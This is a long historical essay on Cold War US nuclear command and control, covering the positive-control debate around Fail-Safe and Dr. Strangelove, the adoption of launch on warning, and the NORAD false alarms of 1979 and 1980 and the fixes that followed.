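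In 1958 SAC tried the procedure with bombers that flew around the clock from a base in Maine. According to *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr 2010), the crews received frequent radio messages that required no answer, and only a different type of message would commit them to combat. If a transmitter broke down, the crews would receive no message and the bombers would turn round.

*Time* accused Burdick and Wheeler of reversing this principle. It reported that SAC had no "fail-safe machines" that could blow a condenser and no black boxes in its cockpits. Each pilot needed a spoken order, given as a series of coded messages. SAC could send these messages only on the president's instructions, and several levels of command had to authenticate them. Wolk argued more generally that any error in positive control would fall "on the margin of safety".

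That is right about most faults, but not all. Positive control makes silence safe, but a spurious message that passed all the checks would send a crew to its target just as a real one would. Codes make it extremely unlikely that random noise would produce such a message. If a code had six letters, for instance, noise would match it about once in 309 million attempts. But the length of a code gives no protection against a fault, or a person, that releases the genuine code by mistake, which is more or less what happens in the novel. *Time* had the better reply to that, pointing out that the machine in question did not exist and that the real procedure required several people to act.

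The effect of positive control therefore depends on what has gone wrong.

| What goes wrong | What the bomber crew receives | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Communications fail after take-off | Nothing | Returns to base |
| Sensors report an attack, and leaders recognise the report as false | Nothing, or an order to return | Returns to base |
| A fault or a rogue officer sends a valid attack order | A valid order | Attacks |
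| Sensors report an attack, and leaders believe the report | A valid order | Attacks |

Hook's argument fully addresses the top row and helps a great deal with the second, because bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and wait. The events of *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* belong in the third row. Nobody in the exchange said much about the last row.

The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) reports a disagreement over whether anyone could stop the bombers once they had a valid order. One view was that SAC had no means of sending a stop order, as in Kubrick's film, whose co-writer George had served in the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command. Bruce Blair told the magazine that codes for ending an attack existed for much of the 1960s and afterwards, and that he used to check them. He served in the early 1970s, so his account is better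 evidence for those years than for 1964.

### Hook and Brustein

The critic Robert Brustein gave the best-known answer to Hook in his February 1964 review of *Dr. Strangelove* for the *New York Review of Books*. He admired the film for releasing "those feelings of impotence and frustration that are consuming us all", as quoted in TCM's *The Critics' Corner on Dr. Strangelove*. In passing, he called Hook's pamphlet an embarrassing performance that used some eighty pages of technical argument to refute a trashy fantasy.

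Stern wrote in to defend Hook, and his exchange with Brustein appeared in March. Brustein found Hook's confidence in military controls "consoling, if not altogether convincing", and called Hook's method a "rationalistic approach to an irrational problem". He did not say which control he doubted. His main complaint was that Hook judged every work of imagination by its effect on national security, a habit he thought led away from freedom.

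Hook (1964) replied that the pamphlet had fewer than 27 small pages, and that *Fail-Safe* had been presented as true, not as fantasy, and had had a "terrific impact". Hook was plainly right about how the novel was presented. Its preface made the claim, and a work that cites the laws of probability can fairly be checked against them. Brustein apologised for the page count. In an answer printed with a letter from three Columbia University readers, including Josephson and Pickard, he maintained that nobody but Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously. That is hard to believe, given that *Time* and a historian at SAC had both refuted them.

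Brustein made a stronger case when he quoted the pamphlet's politics. Hook had joked that if Khrushchev read the novel, its authors might win the Lenin Peace Prize. He had also warned that if hysteria about accidental war spread, the West might cut its defences, the Communists would become bolder, and Western negotiators would make concessions. Each step of this argument needed evidence, and even if all of them were true, they would show only that the book was harmful, not that its account of the danger was wrong.

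Paul Brians takes a position between them in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction. He accepts that people can answer the detailed criticisms in such novels, and had done so, but he thinks the books work mainly as metaphor. In his view, any particular accidental war is extremely unlikely, but it is horrifying that one could happen at all. This is a fair defence of the novel as a story, but it doesn't support the preface's claim that accidental war was more than a possibility.

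### The official replies

The armed forces gave Lumet no help with his film and refused him even stock footage of aircraft, so he repeated the little he could find. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, responded publicly to the fictions in 1964, denying that anyone could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president's approval. An expert at the Institute for Strategic Studies called the events of *Dr. Strangelove* "impossible on a dozen counts".

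The Air Force also made its own film, *SAC Command Post*, in 1963 and 1964. It shows SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha, the warning radars, a system for reporting nuclear explosions on American soil, and the gold telephone that linked SAC to Washington. It also explains positive control and the requirement that crews authenticate an order and act together before they can use a weapon. The film was not secret, but Burr found no evidence that anyone showed it. He suggests that the Johnson administration, which wanted calmer relations with Moscow, may have disliked a film that advertised SAC's readiness for nuclear war. Parts of it also look crude, with paintings used in place of footage of bombers in flight.

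These replies were less candid than they seemed. President Eisenhower had started a programme that gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Burr calls it one of the most sensitive secrets of the Cold War. It resembles Plan R so closely that the plot device in *Dr. Strangelove* that sounded most absurd was the closest to the truth. The Air Force's film left out both the programme and the extent to which a bomber crew could have used its weapons without an order. History News Network's *Almost Everything in “Dr. Strangelove” Was True* goes further and says that American officers could have started a world war on their own.

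Advance permission to act in an emergency is not permission to attack in peacetime, so Gilpatric could have said that a real Ripper would be breaking the rules. The president in the film is told that, and it doesn't help him. The officials had to show that a Ripper would be unable to act, and their case for that was weak. Wolk had complained that alarmists argued without the facts because much of the relevant information was classified. The same secrecy kept readers from checking the officials' reassurances, and in this case it hid evidence against those reassurances.

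The arrangement addressed a weakness of positive control that its defenders seldom mentioned. If bombers turn back unless they receive an order to attack, an enemy can stop them by destroying the president and the transmitters. SAC kept a command post in the air from February 1961 partly to reduce this risk, and advance permission reduced it further. Every such measure makes it easier to retaliate against a real attack but also gives more people the means to launch by mistake.

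### When the order is genuine

Hook was right that a bomber turns back if it receives no order, so the novel's central mechanism would not work. But positive control applies only after someone has decided whether to attack, and it checks that the order is authentic, not that the reasons for it are sound. If the president believed a false radar warning and ordered an attack, the order would come through the right channels with the right codes, and each safeguard that Hook and *Time* described would help it reach the crews intact. The crews would then carry it out. History News Network's *Strangelove on the Square* describes a secret Air Force training film in which a B-52 reaches its positive control point, the crew receives and authenticates the message, and the pilot announces, "We're going in."

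Wolk's answer to this danger was a policy under which the United States would use its strategic forces only after a "clear nuclear assault" on itself or its allies. That leaves open what counts as clear and whether leaders would have time to find out. In the novel, the response to the stray airliner near Greenland could have used up no more than some fuel, but an order to launch Minuteman missiles because of the same blip could not have been reversed.

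## Launch on warning becomes a policy option, 1969–1981

Unlike bombers, Minuteman missiles could not be recalled after launch, but in the early 1960s their hardened silos seemed to make a hasty launch unnecessary. According to a witness's account repeated by the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara furiously told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was secretary of defense and Kennedy was president. He said he would sooner buy 10,000 Minutemen, so that enough would survive an attack.

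Better Soviet missiles weakened that position. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys. A missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten five silos even if the attacker aims two warheads at each, so 200 such missiles could attack all 1,000 Minuteman silos. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, wrote in a report quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980) that within a year or two the Soviet Union could put most American silos at risk with a fairly small part of its missile force.

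Sceptics doubted both the threat and its importance. Virginia Schaefer, in the *Science for the People* article on launch on warning, argued that nobody could test the accuracy of Soviet missiles along the real flight paths, and that the first explosions would disable later warheads. She quoted Paul Warnke, a former arms negotiator, who said that no aggressor would gain from destroying less than a third of the American force. According to an article in *The New York Review of Books*, the Pentagon answered that submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, so a president who had lost the silos could retaliate only by killing civilians on a huge scale.

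If the silos were in danger, the United States could defend the missiles, move them, or launch them before the warheads arrived. Launching them early was by far the cheapest option. The Carter administration planned to hide 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, but the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if Soviet forces kept growing, the plan would need about 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. A fleet of small submarines to carry the missiles would cost about $39 billion to build and run until 2000. Launching from existing silos required better sensors, command posts and radio links, which the Office estimated would cost billions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

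### An alternative to missile defence

In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted to protect the Minuteman silos with Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles. Some leading opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee, had apparently suggested launching the Minutemen on warning instead. The White House called this "dangerous and irresponsible". Lawrence Lynn's figures on false radar reports come from a paper he wrote to help Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, argue against the idea to newspaper columnists.

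Lynn thought a rate of one false alarm a year was possible for the coming satellites. That would be a good record for a sensor, but at that rate a force that launched on satellite data alone would start a war by mistake after about a year on average.

Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote against launch on warning the same year. Schaefer reports that York considered it "technically viable" but feared its consequences after a false alarm, or after a small or accidental Soviet launch. Better sensors would help with false alarms but not with an accidental launch, because the warning would then be correct and full retaliation would still be a catastrophe. York also objected that only a "preprogrammed President" would take part in the decision, and he thought it "morally and politically unacceptable" to decide at such short notice.

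The Soviet side raised the subject at the arms talks in April 1970, when its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that new warning systems would let a government launch the missiles in its silos before the enemy's arrived. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, asked whether governments should plan to fire "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from such systems. The question annoyed General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, who told an American general that as a military man he should know the answer. Smith later cited Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, who had said he hoped the strategy "would never be adopted by any Administration or by any Congress".

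Ogarkov may have understood American practice better than Laird's statement suggested. In 1968 Strategic Air Command planners had called a "fire on warning" doctrine the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack, though politically unacceptable for the moment. Bruce Blair recalls practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, and says that the whole force and its command system were organised around that timing. His account rests on memory. The drills made launch on warning available whatever the official doctrine was, though they do not prove that a president would have ordered it.

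### A capability without a doctrine

Harold Brown, then a member of the arms-talks delegation, wanted the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning, but not necessarily a doctrine of doing so. He thought the ability alone would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Paul Nitze, another delegate, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but admitted that vulnerable silos might force the country into it. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, also worried that the policy could encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis.

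In 1975, Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND took a position close to Brown's. They advised building the means to launch after sensors had assessed an attack, so that no enemy could count on catching the missiles in their silos. They advised against announcing such a launch as policy, because opponents would point out that an accident could start a nuclear war. Builder's group also did not think saving the missiles was important enough to justify a commitment to launch.

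At a meeting of President Ford's National Security Council that December, Fred Iklé called launch on warning "accident prone". Iklé ran the arms control agency and had written RAND's early study of accidental detonations. Kissinger replied that the government could ensure that no missile was launched without "presidential authority". This addressed the fear of a launch by a machine or a rogue officer, but not the danger that a president might believe a false alarm. Kissinger and the Pentagon's leaders preferred to leave Moscow uncertain whether the United States would launch on warning, and Brent Scowcroft, by then the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational.

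Keeping the Soviet Union guessing in this way required it to believe that American crews could launch within minutes. The crews therefore had to be able to do so, which meant they could also launch on a false alarm. The Air Force planned to demonstrate this capability by firing a Minuteman missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a satellite warning. An official who favoured the plan noted that it might "revive emotional responses in Congress". Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled the demonstration.

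### Garwin's case for launching under attack

The physicist Richard Garwin defended the idea in the journal *International Security* in 1979–80. According to Schaefer's summary, Garwin thought that launching under attack would deter a Soviet first strike. He also thought it was morally better than other ways of protecting the missiles, because the missiles would not be aimed at Soviet silos and so the United States could not use them to disarm the Soviet Union by striking first. He proposed elaborate safeguards against error, conceded that some chance of error would remain, and judged the risk worth taking.

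He explained his reason for leaving Soviet silos off the target list in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987). If the Soviet Union had struck first, he said, it would certainly have prepared its remaining missiles to launch under attack, the same tactic that was supposed to save the Minutemen. Those missiles would have left their silos before any American missile could arrive.

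Garwin accepted a higher risk of accidental war in return for a lower risk of deliberate attack. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate Soviet attack on the silos is *a*, and a policy of launching under attack removes that chance completely but adds a yearly chance *e* of launching by mistake. If the two wars would be equally bad, the policy reduces the danger only when *e* is smaller than *a*. Someone who put *a* at one in a hundred could tolerate a fairly imperfect warning system. Someone who agreed with Warnke that submarines and bombers already made the attack pointless might put *a* at one in ten thousand, and would then need a warning system and a president that almost never made mistakes. Nobody could measure either number, so much of the disagreement about false alarms was about how likely the Soviet Union was to attack.

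### The Office of Technology Assessment's verdict

The Office listed launch under attack as one of five feasible ways to base the MX and recommended none of them. It distinguished between keeping the ability to launch under attack, which was already stated American doctrine, and relying on it as the way to protect the missiles. It analyzed the second case, assuming improved equipment that the country might buy.

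The equipment was the easier part. The United States could put warning satellites in unusual high orbits that a ground-launched interceptor would take about 18 hours to reach, and back them up with radars, sensor aircraft and probes on rockets. Each of these could be attacked, but attacking enough of them to blind the system would take time and be very provocative. The Office wrote that the risks came from "the uncertainties of the interface between men and machines". In practice that meant finding the president within a few minutes, even if he was abroad or shaking hands in a crowd.

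An attack that destroyed Washington first would be the hardest case. The government could accept that the missiles would not be launched in time, and retaliate with submarines and bombers. Otherwise, the president could leave coded instructions in advance. To frustrate spies, these might set only the probability of each response, and the probabilities could change daily with world events. Or the authority to launch could pass to the crew of an airborne command post, which might be able to disarm the missiles in flight if the president turned out to be alive and disagreed. The Office endorsed none of these options, and left open the possibility of giving up launch under attack if they proved unacceptable.

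Even with the president on the telephone, he would have less than 15 minutes to decide and would lack important facts. In one of the Office's examples, 50 Soviet missiles carry about 500 warheads towards three of the six Minuteman bases. By the fifteenth minute, the sensors have identified the same targets. At the twentieth, the president may decide not to launch, because half the force is safe, or may launch 50 warheads at Soviet silos while American embassies explain the purpose of the strike. The sensors cannot show why the Soviet Union attacked, and there is no time for diplomacy before the response. The Office acknowledged that the commander of a force able to survive the attack might not know much more soon afterwards, though that commander could still wait before deciding.

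The Office expected some risk of error to remain "despite all safeguards". An error could start a war by accident, or it could keep the missiles in their silos and allow a Soviet first strike to succeed.

### Into the war plan

The secret debate had moved faster. The Pentagon's 1978 study of the missile force apparently found that the United States could already launch on warning. It said this ability might help deter an attack but rejected it as a substitute for better-protected missiles, partly because authority would have to pass quickly to a well-briefed successor if communications with the president failed. A separate review of nuclear targets warned against forcing the president into a "use or lose" choice, yet recommended a launch-on-warning option using only land-based missiles. Brown, now secretary of defense, accepted it as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence.

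Under the review's plan, the option would be ready in 1981 or 1982, but it entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, objected that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also complained that the option targeted empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, and that its explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later attack. He wanted it withdrawn, but his memorandum probably got no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A few weeks later, NORAD's computers falsely reported a Soviet attack.

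Blair describes the adoption of launch on warning as gradual, so the date in the plan marks only one stage. He says Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that missiles alone could not achieve the plan's objectives, and that the option grew during the 1980s to include bombers and submarines. According to the National Security Archive, Blair also believes that earlier safeguards weakened once the option was in the plan, including confirmation that a Soviet nuclear attack was in progress or had already taken place.

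Official US policy was to keep the option of launching on warning without depending on it. Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy said that launch on warning was not American policy but asked for "pre-planned options" to launch vulnerable missiles on warning. Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive said that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but also that Soviet planners must remain strongly uncertain about what it would do. This left a president free either to wait or to launch on sensor data alone. Because the policy depended on Soviet uncertainty, the government could hardly reassure the public by ruling out the second.

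A false alarm therefore posed a danger that it had not in November 1961, when the Pentagon could point out that the bombers would come back. A president might now receive the same kind of false warning along with a prepared plan for launching missiles that nobody could recall. People still controlled the launch, but critics could ask whether a few minutes were enough for that control to work. In *Launch under Attack*, the political scientist Steinbruner (1984) saw the pressure to adopt the strategy as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance, much as Schelling had argued that vulnerable forces make leaders hasty.

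Some opponents of launch on warning supported building new nuclear weapons. William Perry, who had run the Pentagon's research and favoured the MX missile, said he could not discuss the option "without breaking into tears", because it amounted to handing over the decision to start a world war. After a false alarm in June 1980, *The Economist* called launch on warning "madness" and concluded that the United States should build the MX.

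## What failed at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the launch-on-warning option entered the American war plan (the SIOP), a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, and put him into a threat assessment conference, one level below the call that would bring in the president. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of the three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

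Technically, the duty officer should have opened a further call, known as NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have reached the president by phone instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

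Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling space object look "less probable" as the cause. The software was designed to distinguish such an object from a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), and Odom thought the cause might never be known. A year after the alarm, Hart and Goldwater's Senate report gave the cause as a rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. The senators may have had better information, but they gave this explanation in one line, without evidence.

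The radar was an old model that Odom called the "Fuzzy-7". The Air Force's inspector general had reviewed nine warning programmes and counted two as failures, this radar and NORAD's new computer system. His assessment appears in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

### A test attack on the live screens

That system, called 427M, had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. GAO blamed many of its troubles on a 1970 decision that NORAD must use the Pentagon's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD's staff wrote extra software to compensate. NORAD asked for a separate computer to test it on but was refused the money. According to Travaglini's (2023) slides on the system's history, NORAD made the request in 1974, and the work went ahead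 in a partitioned section of the 427M network instead.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated third world war. According to the U.S. Space Force, the simulation was supposed to run on an off-line backup system, but it appeared on the live displays. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it would have sent a real one. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data leaked for three minutes.

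Brown's explanation to Carter is the most detailed early account. Odom passed it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. A 2020 National Security Archive posting gives a figure of 1,400 ballistic missiles, which may include land-based ones. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, and they began the procedures for responding to a mass attack.

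Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had their own lines from the sensors, saw within a minute that something was wrong. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the threat assessment conference concluded that the warning was false.

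The Air Force Historical Foundation counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may have different start and end points. According to a headline on the Archive's 2020 posting, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This contradicts both Brown and the Foundation, and the most likely explanation is that the headline is missing a "no".

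By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither Carter nor Brown was aboard. Brown admitted to Carter that mistakes had been made and promised to revise the procedures for launching the fighters and the command post. The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the National Security Archive, following the political scientist Scott Sagan, reports that there had been no such alert.

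### The tape that nobody loaded

The software was already running as part of a planned test when its output crossed into the regular warning display, and NORAD never managed to explain how. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, soon blamed a NORAD staff member for loading an exercise tape into the wrong computer. This became the familiar story, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. A tape may well have held the simulated attack, since the State Department told NATO that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake.

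A review board spent four months trying to reproduce the 1979 false alarm. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger, told the Air force chief of staff that it "could not be replicated" (Hartinger 1980). A Message Generator Recorder had sent the test data, but Hartinger did not know whether human error, computer error or both had caused it to do so. This uncertainty made the remedy harder to choose. Training can correct a careless operator, but if nobody knows how data crossed from one part of a computer system to another, the safest course is to move the tests to a different system.

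In a letter signed on 14 March, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. In the previous ten days, test data had twice entered the warning network as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer at a new PAVE PAWS radar, not yet in service, treated one simulated target as real. On 6 March a satellite ground station in Australia transmitted test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position. Two accounts differ on whether the operator in Australia or an incorrect order from the United States was at fault.

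In both cases a general was watching the test, and the staff recognised the error at once. Before the second test, everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice and was already connected by telephone. No forces reacted. The new safeguards had prepared people to recognise test data, though they had not kept it out of the live system.

The threat assessment conference later that month concerned real missiles. Soviet forces had fired several in training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The early track of one gave a range of possible impact points, called a threat fan, that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the call lasted five minutes and ended when it became clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the call,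 and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll. No repair to NORAD's computers could have prevented this alarm, because the sensors had correctly detected a launch and only the target was in doubt.

### Whether nuclear forces went on alert in November

Accounts of 9 November differ on whether the alarm reached bomber and missile crews. Brown told Carter that no aircraft with nuclear weapons had been activated, and that nobody had ordered "increased alert measures" for any American nuclear force. *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, a 1981 Harvard Crimson article, reports that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman silos were on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that all the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert".

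Brown's memorandum is the better evidence. He wrote it within two weeks, in secret, to a president who could check it, and he admitted other mistakes in it. But he had a reason to present the event favourably, and he recommended making the same denial first if Congress or the press asked. Some later accounts may have confused November 1979 with June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

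SAC's alert instructions count against Brown's account. Until the summer of 1980, they required the duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of missile attack, and in June he did so in less than two minutes. If the same instructions already applied in November, it is odd that a display of hundreds of missiles did not trigger the same alert. Perhaps the officers spotted the inconsistencies quickly enough to hold back, or missile crews may have received a preliminary warning that Brown did not count as an increased alert.

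### How zeros became missiles

The alarms of June 1980 started in a communications multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly, even when nothing was happening, so that each post could tell that its line was working. The filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater traced the fault to one integrated circuit, a standard 46-cent part numbered 74175, which replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

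A single wrong digit could turn a count of "000" missiles into "002", "020" or "200". In ASCII, the standard computer code for text, "0" is 0110000 and "2" is 0110010, so they differ by one bit. If the multiplexer used ASCII or a similar code, one wrong bit was enough to cause a false warning.

The fault affected different fields and different lines, so each command post saw a different false attack. Brown reported the figures to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

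| Date | SAC | Pentagon command centre | Reserve centre in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020, for six seconds | None reported | 9,000, equally briefly |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; 2,020 six minutes after the first | 200 after twelve minutes, then 220 | None reported |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

Nearly all of these numbers fit the explanation. The 6 could be the sum of three fields with a 2 in each, but the 9,000 is much harder to produce from zeros and 2s. Either the fault was slightly more complicated than the official description, or someone wrote the number down wrong in the few seconds it was visible.

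NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data did not pass through the multiplexer. When SAC called on 3 June to ask about the missiles, NORAD's staff said they had no sign of any. They could not see that their own equipment was sending reports of missiles, because NORAD had no display of its outgoing data.

### Engines running, 3 and 6 June

SAC's display showed the first two missiles at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, and the number rose eighteen seconds later. The duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The crews soon shut the engines down but stayed aboard. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. By then the Pentagon's screens had cleared, and the senior watch officer told its crew to hold there, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

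Every command post soon concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the posts' displays showed different attacks, and the numbers changed in ways that did not fit a real attack. When the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, it listed them all as having already landed.

The duty officer at the Pentagon then opened a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But opening the conference also set off standard precautions, including preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

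According to the National Security Archive, *The New York Times* also reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had been informed. The Pentagon's fact sheet on the alarms mentions neither. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a later reconstruction, notes that the accounts also differ in other details and that Sagan wrote his history of these alarms before many of the documents became public.

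The fault returned three days later, at 3:38 in the afternoon. In Hart and Goldwater's account, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, trying to reproduce the fault. SAC's crews again went to their aircraft and started their engines, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD had installed a program to catch any recurrence, but it did not stop the false messages. GAO lists the event as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers kept the response below that level and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

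In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown's statement is hard to reconcile with the Senate report, unless NORAD reproduced the fault once, on 6 June, and could not do so again. Laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as a cause. Ford Aerospace, a contractor on the system, still concluded that the chip was responsible. That remains the best explanation, though the government's own experts were not completely certain.

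### The three o'clock call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff and later ran the CIA. Gates said he heard it from Brzezinski, and the National Security Archive quotes it at length. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on the way, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom rang a third time to report that other warning systems had detected nothing.

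The Archive dated the call to 9 November when it published its first collection of documents in 2012. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, clearly refers to the alarm that day. But historians usually put that alarm at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was 10:50 in Washington. UPI (2019) reported that the missiles appeared on NORAD's monitors at 3 a.m., perhaps because accounts of the call and the alarm had merged. The first press reports, such as the one summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), said that nobody had considered the alert urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive suspected that officials were hiding the call from the public, but if the call came on another date, the press reports may have been correct.

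The hour of the call fits 3 June much better than November. Odom was certainly on the telephone that night. The National Security Archive published his comment in 2020: "I monitored the call last night – Eerie". The jump from hundreds of missiles to about two thousand also resembles what SAC saw, and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200, though not 250. Kimball's article dates the call to 3 June, but an almost identical version, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), places it in November.

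The June date also has a problem. Odom would have joined the threat assessment conference when it opened, at least twelve minutes after the first false display. By then the duty officers already thought the data were wrong, so it is hard to see why he would have told Brzezinski of a growing attack. Odom's short comment does not mention Brzezinski.

The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) made the memo about Mount Hebo widely known. The memo adds a third possibility. The call on 3 October came before dawn and left Odom counting the minutes, but it concerned a single missile. Odom told Brzezinski about it only afterwards and explained why nobody had called Brzezinski at the time.

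No single date fits the whole story. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined several alarms, taking the hour from one and the exercise from another. A call like this may well have happened, but the story is weak evidence that Brzezinski was a minute from waking Carter on 9 November or any other particular night.

### Repairs

After November, Brown prohibited connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. The permanent solution was the separate computer NORAD had originally wanted, installed in a new test facility in Colorado Springs, outside Cheyenne Mountain, at a cost of $16 million. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the facility began limited work on 29 September 1980.

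After the June alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command posts kept a telephone line open to identify false displays quickly. NORAD then added a screen that showed what it was transmitting and an alarm that would sound if an attack message went out. NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with direct reports from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

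Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check to the messages. The sender treats a message as a long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. If a 0 has become a 2 on the way, the remainders will almost certainly differ, and the receiver can reject the message. The check cannot catch errors introduced before the remainder is calculated. A multiplexer that corrupted a message and then calculated the remainder would send a false attack with a valid check, so NORAD also had programs trace each message through every step of its preparation.

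NORAD's simplest repair was to replace the filler message with one that reported only the state of the line and had no fields for missiles. A faulty chip could still garble the message, but changing a 0 to a 2 would no longer produce a false report of an attack.

None of this removed the causes of the October and March alarms, which had started at the sensors. The Air Force also found wiring errors when it checked more than 400 circuits in the 427M system. In 1985, GAO's testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that the system still used incompatible computers, that its command centre had not yet received an uninterruptible power supply, and that the false events had not stopped.

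## The official inquiries and the defence of human judgment, 1979–1981

NORAD's engineers had made the known faults unlikely to recur, but officials did not promise an end to false alarms. In a July 1980 memorandum, later published by the National Security Archive, Harold Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". He expected people to recognise the next false alarm as they had recognised the others. Two senators reached much the same conclusion that October. This argument, the human-judgment defence, was the official reply to anyone who thought the alarms had nearly started a war.

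### Brown's case to the president

Brown had set out the argument in his memorandum on the November 1979 alarm, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski. The technical causes worried him, but the "higher order of concern" was whether the warning system and the nuclear forces were reliable and under human control, and on that point he found the episode reassuring. Separate lines from the sensors had given officers at SAC and the Pentagon the information they needed, and the officers had used it well despite having little time and conflicting reports. He wrote that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Odom drafted a covering note to Carter, for Brzezinski to sign, which said that in Brown's view the system had been "vindicated".

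The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on reliable computers. A computer error can start a war only if it leads to an irreversible step. In the American system, several groups of people stood between a display and any such step, and some of them could see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. For a false alarm to lead to war, all of them, and then the president, would have to believe it within minutes. They could reverse anything they did before that, such as starting a bomber's engines. Brown's key point was that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

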